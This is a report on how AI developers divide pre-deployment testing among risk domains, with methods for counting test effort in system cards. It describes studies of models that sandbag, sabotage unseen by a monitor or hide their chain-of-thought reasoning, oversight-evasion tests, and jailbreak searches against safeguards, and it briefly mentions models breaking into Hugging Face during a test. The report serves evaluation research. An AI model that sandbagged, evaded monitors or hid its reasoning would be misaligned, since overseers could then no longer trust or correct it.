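# How pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models was divided among risk domains, 2023–2026

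## What developers and governments test before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. Few companies can afford to build one; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before a release, company staff, outside specialists and sometimes a government institute test the model for abilities that could help somebody do great harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. They also test for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving the person the model works for. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test run before release to inform the release decision or the protections around the model.

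### System cards and safety frameworks

The public learns of the results mainly through system cards, which developers publish with their models to report the tests. Some companies call theirs model cards or model reports, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, treat the names as interchangeable. Meta also uses "system cards" for a different kind of document, a library of 22 explanations of how AI does things like rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists these beside OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.

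Developers write their own model cards and decide what to include. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but shared no results. Amazon did much the same with its Nova models.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. In a framework, the developer makes conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices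 make CBRN weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict the model's use and monitor it in real time.

### How a test result reaches a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, describes the usual testing steps in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Staff and subject experts first work out how a harm could occur and which model abilities would make it easier to cause. Testing can then start with little effort, by comparing the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores lower on every test, testing may stop there.

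If it does not, testers look for specific bottlenecks. For example, a novice who wants to make a biological weapon may lack laboratory skill, so testers check whether the model can supply it. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they can simulate a large part of the attack with volunteers, some using the model and some not, and measure how much further those with the model get. In practice, companies run these steps in parallel or out of order.

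Test results often leave some doubt about whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, had passed its threshold for helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of company practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic decided the model needed strong protections anyway, and that it had not passed the higher threshold for novel weapons. Without protections, Meta's Muse Spark met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm. Meta added protections, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and deployed the model.

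In both cases the company assessed its own work. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating such a decision before release. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

Outside testers have even less say, because they depend on companies for access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

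### Six risk domains and a typical test for each

A common test of biological risk is a virology troubleshooting exam. The model reads about a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with an image, and has to find the fault. The nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the best-known version, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes as a test of practical help with wet-lab work. OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The average human score was 40%, and every model compared scored higher.

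The exam's easier format hid a real difference between OpenAI's models o1 and o3. Both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right answer. SecureBio later required the full set of right answers, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

*Chemical.* Testers often use the chemistry section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Its questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would want, but not how to make the weapon itself. Google DeepMind ran this section on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI ran it on Grok 4, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

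Companies tend to report chemistry and biology together, which can hide large differences in how thoroughly they test each. The Future of Life Institute found no chemical evaluation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic's expert panel for Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 had nine specialists in biology and two in chemistry.

The standard cybersecurity exercise is "capture the flag", which human hackers also play. The organiser hides a short piece of text inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the player proves a break-in by retrieving it. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three sets of these puzzles, at roughly undergraduate, graduate and professional level.

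The autonomy domain covers automating AI research, self-replication and working independently for long periods. In a typical test, testers give the model computing power and a research problem, such as making machine-learning code run faster, and compare its result with that of human experts. Google DeepMind used five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of such problems, and left out two because they required internet access, which it considered a security concern.

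The most direct test of a model's persuasiveness is a trial with people. Participants state an opinion, all but a control group talk with the model, and everyone states their opinion again. The model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average change in opinion. These trials require recruiting and paying participants, so developers also use substitutes. xAI tested Grok 4 with MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word. Success at this game is probably weak evidence that a model can change a voter's mind.

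*Misalignment propensity.* These tests check whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. In an automated behaviour audit, a second AI model receives a short instruction describing a situation, then plays the user, and often the surrounding software, over a long exchange. A grader, usually also a model, searches the transcript for deception, sabotage, flattery and similar behaviour. Anthropic's audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a filter for realism, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

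### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The domain names the danger. It leaves open what exactly the testers measured, and three quite different measurements can appear under one heading.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. In biology, they might take a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, give it software tools, and ask it for a working laboratory protocol. Anthropic tests such "helpful-only" versions for this purpose.

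A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 included one with broken web-browsing tools. Testers recorded whether the model reported the failed search or invented an answer.

A safeguard test measures how well the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model work. The tester uses the product with its protections on, asks for the same laboratory protocol, and then tries to get past the refusal by rewording the request.

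These results are not interchangeable. A model may know how to make a toxin but refuse to explain it, in which case the capability is high and the safeguard is working. Another may give a poor answer because it lacks the knowledge, refuses, or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on the test). The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rule out refusal and sandbagging before they treat a low score as evidence of low ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a case study published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards, because looking at only one would have hidden important risks in the models it examined.

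A test's risk domain also does not determine what kind of test it is. Google DeepMind's work on deceptive behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted of "stealth" and "situational awareness" exercises, which test whether a model is able to evade its overseers. These are capability evaluations, although most people would file them under misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, distinguishes tests of maximal capability, tests of safeguards, and "uplift studies", which compare people working with and without a model. It has no separate category for propensity, so the behaviour audits that fill many pages of recent cards do not fit anywhere in it.

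### Why the division of effort matters

A risk domain can look safe just because testers barely examined it. Bengio and colleagues point out that when red-teamers, who play the attacker, find no risk, that does not show the risk is low, particularly if they had limited access or resources. A summary may report a clean result in one line whether it came from a short question set or months of expert work.

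Testing need not be divided equally among domains. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it put biology first in its tests of GPT-5.5 because biological threats are potentially more severe. Extra testing is also more useful in some domains than in others. If a model fails an easy chemistry quiz, another hundred hours of chemistry testing will probably not change the conclusion, while the same hundred hours might resolve an uncertain result in cyber.

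Testing some risk domains more than others can be sensible, but outsiders seldom learn the reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of 12 companies monitor between two and four risk domains, that most do not explain why they included some risks and excluded others, and that none publishes probability or severity scores for ranking the risks.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public record of testing hours or budgets by domain. The provisions that the Future of Life Institute quotes from three new state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside involvement and other steps taken under their frameworks, but do not mention hours or money. STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests,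 covers how long a company allowed for interpreting results before deployment, but not what the testing cost. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that companies state before training which teams will test the model and with what support, so that others can later check whether they kept to the plan.

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Figures like these show how much the cost of tests can vary, but they don't show what share of the total goes to each domain. Outsiders have to estimate that from the model cards.

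### Timeline, 2023–2026

- 2023: OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March, and the first safety frameworks followed later in the year. Around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study and test advanced models.
- 2024: At the Seoul summit in May, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks. The British and American institutes began testing models before release.
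- 2025: Several developers rewrote their frameworks, some adding harmful manipulation or misalignment. Alignment assessments grew long. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 29 pages of alignment assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, released in May; the equivalent part of the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that year, ran from page 50 to page 114.
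- 2026: Some system cards passed 200 pages. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the middle of a safety test.

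## Choosing the documents and the measure of effort

To estimate how developers divide their testing, one must choose which documents to read and what to count in them. Without published hours or budgets, the count has to be a proxy, something in the documents that should increase with the amount of testing. Different proxies can rank the same domains differently, even within a single system card.

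### Which documents to compare

A workable rule is to count only the flagship model's system card from each model generation. Counting every card would give the most weight to whichever company releases most often. It would also count some work twice, because developers refer back to their earlier cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the biological safeguards and takes most of its cyber threat model from the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A card that covers several models still counts once, as with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Sol, Terra and Luna.

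The right version of each card is the one the developer published at launch, without later appendices. Tests that finished after the release could not have informed the decision to release. Developers have also had more time to add to older cards, so counting the additions would make earlier models look better tested before release than they were. For example, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and planned to repeat the tests on the released model. If OpenAI adds those results to the card, the biology section will cover more testing than was done before the April 2026 release.

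Some developers also publish risk reports, which use test results and other evidence to argue for an overall judgement of danger. It is best to note these reports beside the count rather than include them in it. If a company moved 20 pages on sabotage from its card to a risk report, it would appear from the card alone to have cut back on sabotage testing, and the note would correct that impression. Adding the report's pages to the card's total would make the many companies that publish no such report look less thorough for that reason alone.

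No rule for selecting documents can make up for companies publishing very little. Reed and colleagues compared chemical and biological reporting using one system card per company, and included only companies that had published enough to compare, so their findings describe the more open developers. Any count taken from system cards has the same bias, because a company that tests a lot but reports little will appear to do little testing.

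### Page spans and shares

Pages are the easiest thing to count. A section's page span is the next section's starting page minus its own. In the GPT-5.5 card, the biological and chemical section starts on page 21 and the cybersecurity section on page 28, so the first spans seven pages. Readers can apply this rule using only the contents page, and two people who apply it will get the same answer.

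The rule is slightly inaccurate because sections often start partway down a page. It gives seven pages for any section that starts on page 21 and ends on page 28, but such a section could fill anywhere from just over six pages to almost eight. The error is always less than one page.

Cards differ greatly in length, so the next step is to turn each count into a share:

s(d) = x(d) / Σx

Here x(d) is the amount counted for domain d, and Σx is the sum of those amounts over all risk domains. The formula works for pages, tests or any other proxy. The GPT-5.5 card has 43 pages, of which 25 come under the four headings counted here. The rest cover safeguards and subjects outside the risk domains, such as medical advice, factual errors and gender stereotypes.

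### The GPT-5.5 card counted two ways

In the second count, each separately titled test and each outside organisation's evaluation counts as one. The count excludes the bug bounty, in which selected researchers try to break the biological safeguards, because it takes place after launch.

OpenAI reports seven in-house tests under biology and chemistry, plus one evaluation by SecureBio and one by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It reports four in-house tests under cybersecurity, plus evaluations by CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. It reports four tests, all in-house, under "AI self-improvement", its heading for automated AI research.

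Alignment also has four tests. In two of them, OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations or internal coding sessions with the new model and looks for misbehaviour. The other two concern the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. One checks whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and other properties by reading the chain of thought, and the other checks whether the model can alter its reasoning on request, which might help it hide something.

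| OpenAI's heading | Pages | Share of pages | Named tests | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 7 | 28% | 9 | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 24% | 7 | 29% |
| AI self-improvement | 4 | 16% | 4 | 17% |
| Alignment | 8 | 32% | 4 | 17% |
| Total | 25 | 100% | 24 | 100% (rounded) |

Alignment ranks first in OpenAI's card by pages and joint last by tests. Someone could therefore cite the card accurately to argue either that OpenAI concentrates on alignment or that it neglects it.

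The gap arises mainly because OpenAI writes much more about each alignment test. The section has eight figures, and two of its pages are almost entirely figures. Several paragraphs explain why the monitor did worse on two sets of health questions. Most of the biology tests get half a page or a page, with a description and a score, although some took a lot of work to prepare. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and devised three faults for each.

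Neither ranking is very firm. Alignment leads biology by one page, which is within the error of the page rule. The tie for last place depends on how we classify an evaluation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports this evaluation under a separate heading, "Sandbagging". If it counts as alignment, alignment has five tests and self-improvement is alone in last place. The page count would not change, because Apollo's section and the next one both start on page 38, so Apollo's has a span of zero. Cases like this need coding rules, which are a separate step.

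Including the safeguard sections would change the ranking again. They add about one page for biology and chemistry and four for cyber. Cyber would then have ten pages, ahead of alignment and biology at eight each. This is a good reason to count safeguard tests separately from tests of the model itself.

The test counts also depend on how finely one divides the work. Irregular ran two sets of challenges on GPT-5.5, one for individual skills and one for long attacks, and they count here as one evaluation. OpenAI's test of whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning is a collection of tests. The company has stopped using two of them since GPT-5.4 because their grading was unreliable, but this does not lower the count of named tests.

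### Layout and reused text

Page counts are a less reliable measure when the comparison covers several cards. The GPT-5.5 card has 43 pages and about 98,400 characters of text. The GPT-5.6 card, published less than three months later, has 80 pages and about 144,000 characters. The page count grew by 86% and the text by 46%. At the density of the earlier card, the later one would have filled about 63 pages, so roughly 17 of the 37 extra pages come from layout and figures.

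The pages are looser because of added figures and table columns. The GPT-5.5 card has 22 numbered figures, and its successor has at least 48. OpenAI plotted many results as curves of a model's score against the amount of reasoning it does, where earlier cards gave a single score. Many tables also have columns for three new models instead of one.

Using shares solves part of this problem, because each domain keeps its share if wider margins stretch every section by a fifth. Shares don't correct for curves, which take up more room in domains with many scores to plot than in those where the findings are mostly verbal. The full series of OpenAI's cards is needed to judge whether its balance of testing actually changed between these two.

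Counting characters instead of pages removes the effect of margins and figures, but it still counts reused text as if it reflected new testing. For example, the self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card opens with the conclusion that GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model, did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold. The passage looks like a leftover from the earlier card.

A count of named tests is less sensitive to layout, though the tests can become harder to find. The contents page of the GPT-5.5 card lists every test under its domain, but the one in the GPT-5.6 card lists only the domain headings, so counting its tests means going through the body.

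### Counting test items

A finer measure would be the number of questions or tasks in each test, which would at least distinguish large tests from small ones. OpenAI gives the size of many of its tests in the GPT-5.5 card, including 350 virology questions, 108 questions on published laboratory protocols, 15 simulated network attacks, and 41 bugs from its own research experiments. The suite in which the model is told to alter its reasoning has over 13,000 tasks.

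On this measure, one alignment suite would far exceed everything else in the table, but its tasks probably took little work to make. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. By contrast, for each of the 15 network attacks, somebody had to build an imitation computer network with weaknesses that a real attacker might find, and OpenAI then ran the model on it 16 times.

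Some of the most demanding work has no item count. In a test called VulnLMP, GPT-5.5 searched widely used software, including web browsers, for unknown security flaws, in campaigns lasting several days. OpenAI does not give a number of tasks, and it is hard to say what would count as one task.

The number of items can also depend on how a dataset is designed. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into four risk categories. They capped the number of items from each benchmark so that no single source would dominate. The cap makes sense for a dashboard that compares models, but it means that the number of items in a category reflects the cap at least as much as concern about the risk.

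### Expert hours, computing and outside testers

Expert hours would probably be the best measure in biology, where a few specialists do much of the work. System cards tend to give the number of people but not their hours. The GPT-5.5 card reports that 19 scientists with PhDs answered the protocol questions to provide a human score for comparison, and 12 did so for TroubleshootingBench. A developer can reuse such scores for later models, so the work may have been done for an earlier release.

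OpenAI does report one figure in hours. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, meaning a method that bypasses them for many different prohibited requests. This measures how long the safeguards resisted attack. The institute's testing as a whole must have taken longer, since it also examined the model's hacking ability.

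The amount of computing used is a natural measure of effort for long automated tests. The UK institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words that a model reads or writes) for each attempt at a narrow cyber task, and up to 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. Its scores were still improving at those limits. The amount actually used could be much lower, however.

Most published results don't report even a token limit. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked what information accompanied 101,955 public results for 5,816 models. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as one entry, and 95.6% of entries did not report a token limit. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, taking many steps by itself, no entry included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. The results cover much more than dangerous-capability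 tests, but nobody could reconstruct computing effort from records like these.

Developers' own reports were the least complete. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had published a model's results on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the developers had reported none. Measuring effort by the amount of computing used would therefore mean guessing most of the numbers for the companies being compared.

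The one very large direct figure is in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI processor. OpenAI counts in A100 equivalents ("A100e"), which convert the work of different chips into hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do this much work.

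This figure does not belong under cyber alone, although OpenAI scored the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. The attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks in an early round and on none after OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. A universal jailbreak by definition works across many kinds of request, and GPT-5.6's monitoring has a common design for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, so a single search can test protections in several domains at once. OpenAI does not divide the hours among these domains, and an outsider would have no basis for dividing them.

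Even an exact division of the search would not show the balance of testing as a whole, because the search was a safeguard test and the card has no matching figure for the capability or alignment tests. The GPT-5.5 card has no comparable figure either. The human red-teaming of GPT-5.6's safeguards is also difficult to divide by domain. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks under both cyber and biological criteria for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports their work as a single campaign.

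The number of outside testers is easier to find. For GPT-5.5, three organisations tested cyber abilities, two tested biology and none tested self-improvement. One, Apollo, tested alignment, if its evaluation belongs in that category. Cyber ranks first by this count, but not by number of pages or named tests. The count is useful for showing where a developer let outsiders look, but it is a poor guide to total effort because it omits the company's own work and treats all engagements as equal. SecureBio had from 2 to 9 April to examine GPT-5.5, and another tester might have had a day or a month.

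Counting named tests is probably the least bad way to compare effort over several years. Nearly every detailed card names its tests, a change of layout does not alter their number, and a reader can move a test to another domain when the developer's heading is misleading. The main weakness is that the count gives VulnLMP the same weight as a set of multiple-choice questions. Page counts are a useful check. An increase in a domain's share is fairly believable if it appears in both tests and pages, but when the two measures disagree, as they do for GPT-5.5, the card does not show which domain got the most work.

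### Two earlier audits

At least two research groups have already counted something close to this, and it is easy to mistake their results for measurements of effort.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether public benchmarks cover the risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code accompanies the EU's AI Act and lists what developers of the most powerful models should assess. The group searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks they used, then chose six, with 194,955 questions in total. Five were in common use, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer set added as a test case.

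An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted every question into the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check its work. Chance-corrected agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect.

More than 100,000 of the questions concerned models' tendency to make things up. Only 31 

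concerned offensive cyber abilities, 17 CBRN weapons and five autonomy. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

These numbers give good reason to doubt that public benchmarks are enough to show compliance with the Code, which was the question the group had asked. They are not evidence that developers ignore the risks. Almost 60% of the questions came from MMLU, a huge collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and there is no reason to expect it to test self-replication. The survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's biology tests, but these were not among the six benchmarks chosen. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that their corpus leaves out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that companies commission.

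The GPT-5.5 card shows how much this can matter. It names four tests of automated AI research, which had no questions in the audit. A study of public benchmarks could not have included one of these tests, because it consists of 20 real problems from inside OpenAI, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

The second audit, the comparison with the STREAM checklist, did examine system cards. Reed and colleagues used the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the chemical and biological benchmarks in them, two analysts separately judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

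Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to score. Sixteen of these were met in full or in part by at least one card for at least one test, eight of them in full. No card met the other seven. For example, none contained a sample question or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reporting also varied within a card. In the o3 card, OpenAI met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its protocol questions and eight of 22 for a set of long written answers on biological risk.

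The comparison covers only one pair of domains, so it cannot show how a company divided its work among all of them. Within that pair, it measures how well a developer described its benchmarks. A company could have raised its score without further testing by copying the number of questions and the human scores from a benchmark's original paper. This version of STREAM does not cover red-teaming or trials with volunteers, so months of red-teaming or a large trial would have made no difference to the score.

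## Assigning each test to a risk domain

Calculating each domain's share of the named tests requires first assigning each test to a domain. The easy way is to use the developer's own headings, which gives a "share by heading". But developers file similar tests under different headings, and they sometimes move tests from one heading to another. A "share by fixed coding" avoids this problem by sorting every test into the same six domains in every year, whatever the developer called it.

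Most of the examples here come from two Anthropic documents, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single model that the company offers with two levels of protection.

### The coding rule

Each test belongs in the domain of the harm it is meant to assess, which can differ from the subject of its questions. In its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic used part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. Researchers dampened the model's internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether its scores changed. A change might have revealed that the model was holding back. The harm at issue is a model deceiving its testers, so this test belongs under misalignment.

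Then mark the test as capability, propensity or safeguard. It is usually enough to look at what the testers told the model to do:

- They told it to do the dangerous thing and tried to get its best performance: capability.
- They made a harmful request and counted refusals or blocks: safeguard.
- They did not ask for the harm and watched whether it happened anyway: propensity.

A test's title can be misleading. "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" is a capability evaluation because it measures what the model can do. The screening in its title is done by companies that make DNA to order and is not a safeguard on the model. "Malicious use of Claude Code" is a safeguard test in the cyber domain. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 prohibited requests, ten times each, and counted refusals.

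Separating capability tests from safeguard tests can change the counts considerably. In the cyber chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card, four tests come under "Capability evaluations" and five under headings about safeguards. Counting all nine as capability tests would more than double the apparent amount of capability testing.

A test counts if the developer reports it in a section on one of the six domains or relies on it in a judgement about one of them. All other tests get the code "outside". These include tests of bias and child safety, as well as tests of radiological and nuclear risks, which none of the six domains covers.

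Some tests will still fit two domains. The coder should then apply these tie-breaks in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Follow the harm the developer describes, even if the label above the description suggests another domain.
2. Ask who would be doing wrong. If a person is misusing the model, choose the domain of that misuse. If the model is acting on its own initiative, choose misalignment.
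3. Prefer a specific harm to a general ability. A long, independent task in pathogen design goes under biology, although long independent work is also a sign of autonomy.
4. Keep the code that the same test received in an earlier card.

The last tie-break requires a register of past decisions, which should describe what each test does because names change. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" and said the underlying evaluation was the same. It also merged "hate" and "harassment" into one evaluation, which lowers the number of tests by one but doesn't show that OpenAI tested any less. These categories are outside the six domains, but tests inside the domains can also be renamed or merged.

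This report assigns most tests to a single domain. It splits a test only when the developer gives separate results for two domains, and then counts half a test in each. The expert red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 is split between chemistry and biology because Anthropic reports the ratings from its specialists in each field separately. The equal split is arbitrary, but Anthropic doesn't say how much time each group spent, so any other split would be a guess.

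### How two coders check their agreement

Two people should code the full list separately, working from descriptions of the tests with the section headings removed, because coders who see the headings may copy the developer's classification. They then compare their codes for the domains and, separately, for the capability, propensity and safeguard marks.

The plain percentage of matches is too flattering, because two people who guessed would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

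κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tests on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each domain. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. Two coders have sorted 40 tests:

| Domain | Coder A | Coder B | Tests both put here |
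|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Chemical | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyber | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misalignment propensity | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 34 |

They agree on 34 of 40 tests, so p_o is 0.85. To get p_e, multiply the two coders' totals in each row, add up the results and divide by 40 squared:

p_e = (144 + 4 + 90 + 24 + 4 + 88) / 1,600 = 354 / 1,600 ≈ 0.22

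κ = (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.81

Coder A assigned 20% of the tests to misalignment and coder B assigned 28%, even though their overall agreement was close to what Prandi and colleagues found between their AI model and their human experts, a level most people would call good. Four of the six disagreements were tests that A put under cyber or autonomy and B put under misalignment, so the differences mostly add up instead of cancelling out.

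A good kappa is therefore not enough to make the shares reliable. The coders should also publish the shares each got before they discussed their disagreements, because a list they agreed on afterwards would not show how many cases were close.

### Sabotage tests under an alignment heading

Anthropic puts "Sabotage capability evaluations" in the alignment chapter of the Opus 4.6 system card, although they measure what the model can do. In this kind of test, testers generally tell the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one together while another model monitors it, and they measure how often the harmful task goes unnoticed. Because the testers ordered the sabotage, a high score is no evidence that the model would choose to do it.

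The sabotage tests go under misalignment by the first tie-break, because the harm Anthropic describes in the later card is a system that takes misaligned actions and hides them from its overseers. Anthropic lists this threat model, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", under *autonomy*, so a coder who followed the label would choose autonomy instead.

These tests belong here because they help assess the same harm as propensity evaluations, although the domain's full name, misalignment propensity, describes them poorly. They are marked as capability tests, so a reader who wants only propensity evaluations can exclude them.

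The same code applies to tests of whether a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI reports these tests under "Alignment", and Anthropic reports them in its alignment chapter, under "Capabilities related to evading safeguards".

### Sandbagging under two different chapters

Anthropic also reports "Potential sandbagging on dangerous-capability evaluations" under alignment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has an alignment chapter too, but it places "Research Category Update: Sandbagging" in the chapter on the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. Counting by heading would therefore put this work under alignment for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Under the fixed coding, it counts as misalignment for both. Anthropic's checks are propensity evaluations, since nobody told the model to underperform.

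A sandbagging check could reasonably be filed under the domain whose tests it examines, since it can be seen as quality control for those tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic also searched about 200 tasks for scores that fell during training and found eight: five on CBRN, two on AI research and one on cyber.

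Anthropic doesn't give the domains of the 1,000 transcripts for the February model. It does for Mythos 5.1, the September model, for which it sampled 500 transcripts from biological tests and 300 from cyber tests. It is better to keep each check whole, because a coder could split only the September check by domain, and the two cards would then no longer be comparable.

### AI research tasks and ordinary coding

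The autonomy section of the Opus 4.6 system card includes tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Doing this well is a step towards automated AI research, but it is also ordinary programming skill, which developers measure to sell their models. In the chapter on general capabilities, Anthropic reports results on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It also uses 45 of the hardest problems as an autonomy test.

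The 45-problem version is a capability evaluation in the autonomy domain under the coding rule, because Anthropic uses it to judge whether the model can do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The count excludes the full version.

The general capabilities chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card has seven headings in a row for coding and terminal benchmarks. Counting these as autonomy tests might make autonomy look like a major safety priority because Anthropic was advertising the model's coding ability. One could still argue for a looser rule that counts every coding benchmark, since they all track progress towards automating software work.

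A measure of effort should include tests that the developer ran but did not base its decision on, because running them still took work. Excluding them would remove almost all of the domain's tests for Opus 4.6. The model had passed the thresholds on most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

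### CyberGym in the general capabilities chapter

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports it in the general capabilities chapter, between a tool-use test and a set of tests on very long documents, and the cyber section has no heading for it.

The benchmark, which has 1,507 tasks, nonetheless belongs under cyber as a capability evaluation. Anthropic cites the model's 66% score in its conclusions on cyber risk, as part of the evidence that its cyber tests have become too easy. A coder who read only the cyber section would miss the benchmark.

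The same treatment has to apply to biology, or the count will be biased toward cyber. Anthropic describes BioMysteryBench, a set of computational biology problems, in the life sciences part of the general chapter and calls the tasks beneficial. But it also lists the benchmark among its biological risk results and says the benchmark informs the assessment. BioMysteryBench therefore counts once, under biology.

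### Influence campaigns under agentic safety

In the Mythos 5.1 card, "Malicious agentic influence campaigns" is part of the chapter on agentic safety, along with tests of malicious coding and of hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of the model access to simulated social media platforms and told it to run two campaigns, each lasting several weeks, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and the other to inflame social divisions.

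This test is a capability evaluation and should be assigned to the persuasion domain. It could also be classed as an autonomy test, because the model has to create accounts, deal with bans and keep the operation going. However, the third tie-break gives priority to the specific harm, which here is manipulation of the public.

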